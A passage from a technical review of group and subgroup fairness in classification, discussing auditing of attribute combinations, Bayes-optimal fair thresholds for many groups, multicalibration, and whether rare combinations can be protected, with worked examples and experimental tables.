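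Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no algorithm can solve this problem in polynomial time for every dataset, even when groups are defined only by fixing the values of some attributes. This hardly matters for ten attributes, because a computer can check all 59,048 groups. With thirty attributes there are about 2 × 10^14 groups, so the auditor has to use a heuristic such as linear regression. Any disparity the heuristic finds is real in the data, but it may miss a badly treated group.

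Estimating the size-weighted gaps for all the full combinations to a given precision requires a sample that grows only in proportion to the number of attributes. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that the sample must grow at least in proportion to the number of groups if a test has to detect a gap of fixed size even in a tiny group. The weighted guarantee needs less data because it gives small groups little protection. A group with 1/1,024 of the population can have a size-weighted gap of at most about 0.001, however badly the classifier treats it.

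### Experiments with subgroup fairness

The first test used the Communities and Crime dataset, which describes 1,994 American communities with 122 features. The classifier predicted which communities were in the top 30% for violent crime. The auditor could combine 18 protected attributes, most of them about race, such as the racial make-up of the residents and of the police. Without a fairness constraint, the classifier was wrong for about 12% of communities, and its largest size-weighted gap was about 0.025. Removing the gap entirely raised the error rate to about 21%, compared with 30% for always predicting low crime.

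*An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) found a compromise that lost less accuracy on the same data. Raising the error rate from 12% to 16% cut the α_g-weighted gap from 0.026 to below 0.005. For a group with an α_g of 10%, the unweighted gap falls from 26 percentage points to less than 5.

They then asked whether such a search is necessary, or whether constraining each attribute separately already protects the combinations. For the comparison they used the method of Agarwal and colleagues on four datasets:

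| Data | Examples | Protected attributes | Subgroup disparity after constraining attributes separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,994 | 18 | Much larger than with the auditor |
| Law school | 2,053 | 4 | About the same |
| Adult | 2,021 | 3 | Considerably larger |
| Student grades | 396 | 5 | Larger |

On the student data, the auditor's method eliminated the disparity it could detect and raised the error rate by 2 percentage points. Constraining the attributes separately left a size-weighted gap of at least 0.002 and raised the error rate by more than 3 points. The law school result shows that separate constraints are sometimes enough, but the number of attributes doesn't predict when, because separate constraints were not enough on Adult, which has even fewer protected attributes.

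A heuristic auditor could miss a group and make the classifier seem fairer than it is. To check this, Kearns and colleagues reduced Communities and Crime to two protected attributes, the percentages of white and Black residents, and tested 400 groups directly. At first, 61% of the groups had a size-weighted gap above 0.02. After about 1,300 rounds, every gap was below 0.0028. The heuristic therefore worked well with two attributes, although searching is also easiest in that case.

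The game did not always converge. On Adult, the error rate and disparity were still fluctuating after about 180,000 rounds. The theoretical guarantee is weak here because it allows the disparity to exceed γ by roughly 1/C. Both studies set C to 10, so the permitted excess was about 0.1, which is several times the disparity of the unconstrained classifier on Communities and Crime.

A more serious limitation is that both studies measured accuracy and fairness on the training data. Both cite a standard bound on how much the disparity could differ on new data. With constants left out, the bound is about 0.7 for Communities and Crime, far above the gaps in question. Actual differences are usually much smaller than such bounds, but these experiments don't show how much of the improvement would hold for new people. A search through so many groups could easily find some whose disparity is due to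 chance.

### The best rule for two labels and many groups

Other researchers take the groups as given and ask which fair rule makes the fewest mistakes. Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness*, answered this for two labels. Under exact demographic parity, the bank approves an applicant in group a if her probability of repaying exceeds

½ + t_a / (2π_a)

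where π_a is the group's share of the population and the numbers t_a add up to zero. If three groups make up 60%, 30% and 10% of applicants, values of 0.06, −0.03 and −0.03 give thresholds of 0.55, 0.45 and 0.35.

These thresholds are easy to find even for many groups. The bank picks a threshold for the first group, which determines that group's approval rate, and then finds a threshold for each of the other groups that gives the same rate. If the resulting t_a add up to more than zero, the thresholds are too high and the bank tries a lower threshold for the first group. The work grows only in proportion to the number of groups, because each group has one threshold and its approval rate always falls as that threshold rises.

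Zeng and colleagues also solved the two-group problem with a tolerance, which is simpler than the same problem with more groups because there is only one gap to limit. With more groups, some may end up at the upper edge of the permitted range, some at the lower edge and others inside it. Eight groups have up to 3^8 = 6,561 such patterns, and nobody knows in advance which one is right. Their result for more than two groups therefore covers only exact parity.

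Their 2024 paper, *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints*, extends the theory to equalized odds and to decisions made without knowing the applicant's group. It also proves that, for disparities such as the gap in approval rates, each further reduction lowers accuracy by at least as much as the last. However, Yang, Huang and Chang (2025) write in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* that the 2024 paper still requires exact fairness when there are more than two groups.

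Yang, Huang and Chang allow a tolerance for any number of groups. For demographic parity, where each group's approval rate must be close to the overall rate, their rule approves an applicant if her probability of repaying exceeds

½ + Σ_m (λ_m / π_m) s_m(x) − Λ

Here s_m(x) is the probability that she belongs to group m, which is 1 or 0 if the bank knows her group, and Λ is the sum of the multipliers λ_m. As with the offsets for many labels, only groups at the edge of the permitted range have a nonzero multiplier. In the example with three groups, suppose only the smallest is at its limit, with a multiplier of −0.01. Its threshold is then 0.5 − 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.41, and the threshold for the other two is 0.51. Their threshold also changes because approving more people in the smallest group raises the overall rate used in the limit.

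The theorem guarantees that suitable multipliers exist but gives no formula for them. Chen and colleagues and Xian and Zhao had already derived similar rules with a tolerance for many groups. Yang, Huang and Chang add a version for equal accuracy, a method that works during training, and limits on ratios as well as differences. For example, a ratio limit can require each group's approval and refusal rates to be at least 80% of the overall rates. If the bank approves 30% of all applicants, each group's approval rate must then be between 24% and 44%.

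Both proposed algorithms start by estimating the probability that an applicant has each combination of group and true label. The first puts these estimates and an ordinary prediction of repayment into the formula above. The second turns the estimates into a separate penalty for each applicant and trains a new classifier. If the formula gives a threshold of 0.41, the penalty is 0.41 for approving a defaulter and 0.59 for refusing a repayer.

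Yang, Huang and Chang tested the algorithms on Adult and COMPAS with sex and race, each reduced to two values. In their plots, the new methods usually balanced accuracy and fairness better than the reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues and Xian and Zhao's LinearPost, especially when group membership wasn't used. The training method often did better than the formula, particularly on COMPAS. With only four groups, however, the experiments barely test how the methods perform with many groups. Yang, Huang and Chang also chose the multipliers by grid search, which is impractical for many groups, though they suggest convex optimization as an alternative.

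### Overlapping groups and many labels together

Yang, Cisse and Koyejo derived a rule in 2020 that covers any number of labels and overlapping groups. Each full combination of attributes has its own table, which lists the loss from giving each label to people with each true label. The hospital gives a patient the label with the lowest expected loss. In general, the best rule randomizes between two such tables.

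A patient's costs include one adjustment for every protected group she belongs to, so the tables are not independent. For demographic parity by sex and by race, the two offsets add. If women get an offset of +0.03 for "urgent" and Black patients get +0.04, a Black woman gets +0.07. With ten binary attributes and five labels, protecting one attribute at a time takes 40 free offsets, while protecting every combination of attributes takes 4,092. The hospital can also estimate each of the 40 from a large group.

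Using fewer offsets is also why the approach cannot rule out gerrymandering. When the offsets for sex and race are added together, the totals for Black men and white women have the same sum as the totals for Black women and white men. No choice of these offsets can therefore raise both of the first two combinations relative to both of the others. To do that, the hospital needs a separate offset for at least one combination of sex and race.

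Their algorithm, GroupFair, adjusts the multipliers in rounds. It can retrain the classifier in each round, as Agarwal and colleagues do, or estimate the label probabilities once and recalculate only the costs. On Adult, protecting each attribute separately took about 213 seconds with retraining and 11 without. The faster version exceeded the fairness limit more often on new data, perhaps because of errors in the estimated probabilities.

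They also protected every group that fixes some of the attributes, using the size weights of Kearns and colleagues. Instead of searching for the worst group, GroupFair lists all the groups that occur in the data. The trade-offs between accuracy and fairness were about the same, but the training times were very different:

| Data | Auditor's search | GroupFair, retraining | GroupFair, fixed probabilities |
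|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2,214 seconds | 817 seconds | 700 seconds |
| German Credit | 822 seconds | 40 seconds | 13 seconds |
| Law school | 1,674 seconds | 49 seconds | 18 seconds |

Listing the groups is therefore faster when there are few attributes. It becomes impractical with 18 attributes, which give about 387 million groups even if each attribute has only two values. All the experiments used two labels, so they don't test the part of the theory that covers more.

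### What two-group benchmarks leave out

Many experiments on fair classification compare only two groups, which can leave almost no disparity to correct, as in some of the census datasets in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*. ACSIncome kept a clear disparity but still became a much easier problem. The most accurate classifier violated equalized odds by 0.38 with four racial groups and by 0.16 with only white and Black people.

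Some increase in disparity is expected when going from two groups to four, because four groups have six pairs and the measure takes the largest gap. Sampling noise probably explains little of the increase, since the dataset has 1.6 million people. Reaching a disparity of 0.10 requires a reduction of 0.06 in the two-group version and 0.28 in the four-group version. Even so, the study found that adjusting thresholds on the most accurate model matched or beat the other methods in both versions.

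### Accurate probabilities in every group

Multicalibration is a different kind of guarantee, which requires scores to be calibrated within every group from a large family, including overlapping groups. Kearns and colleagues note that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed it independently. If a score predicts a 70% chance of repayment, calibration requires that about 70% of the people in each group with that score repay. A score can be calibrated for the population as a whole while overestimating Black women's chances and underestimating Black men's, but not if it must be calibrated separately for each combination of race and gender.

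Multicalibration concerns the accuracy of scores, not whether groups receive equal decisions. If 80% of one group and 50% of another would repay, a score that predicts repayment perfectly is multicalibrated, but a bank that follows it will approve the groups at different rates. Multicalibration doesn't require the bank to make a good score worse, but it also doesn't guarantee demographic parity or equalized odds. It can be combined with the offset methods, which rely on accurate probabilities within each group.

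Multicalibration faces the same computational obstacle, since someone has to find the groups in which the score is wrong. Multicalibration is also harder to check when there are more labels. With five labels instead of two, an auditor has to collect people with similar lists of five probabilities rather than similar single scores, and a small group may contain very few such people.

### Whether to protect rare combinations

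The argument for protecting every combination of attributes is that people can be treated badly because of a particular combination, and nobody knows beforehand which one. Yang, Cisse and Koyejo cite a study in which facial recognition performed particularly poorly for Black women. Averages for women and for Black people would have understated the problem. But when there are many attributes, most combinations contain few people or none, so enforcing equal rates for all of them means correcting many differences that are just noise.

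Giving small groups less weight avoids this, but Kearns and colleagues reduce the weight more than sampling error requires. When a group shrinks from 10% of the population to 1%, the standard error of its rate grows about threefold, while the permitted gap grows tenfold. In the audit by Grazioso and colleagues, international men are 0.68% of the students. With γ at 0.005, a size-weighted limit on demographic parity would let the rate for these men differ from the overall rate by up to 74 percentage points. Weighting by the square root of group size would match the noise more closely, but it would need more data than the weighting Kearns and colleagues use.

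Merging rare groups bases each estimate on more people, and may be the only option when a combination of attributes has only five members. It works if the merged groups are treated alike. Suppose a bank approves 60% of 300 Black men, 20% of 100 Black women and 50% of everyone. If the bank merges the two groups, their combined rate is 50%, the same as the overall rate, and the audit no longer shows a disparity. The experiments on the Brazilian exam data carry this risk, since most of them combine five racial categories into two.

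The bank could use different groups for auditing and for correction. It could report results for every combination with a margin of error but impose constraints only on groups large enough to measure. Additive offsets for single attributes would still adjust decisions for people in rare combinations, using data from the larger groups they belong to. The bank would have to collect more data or review individual cases to find out whether a rare combination differs from what its separate attributes suggest.
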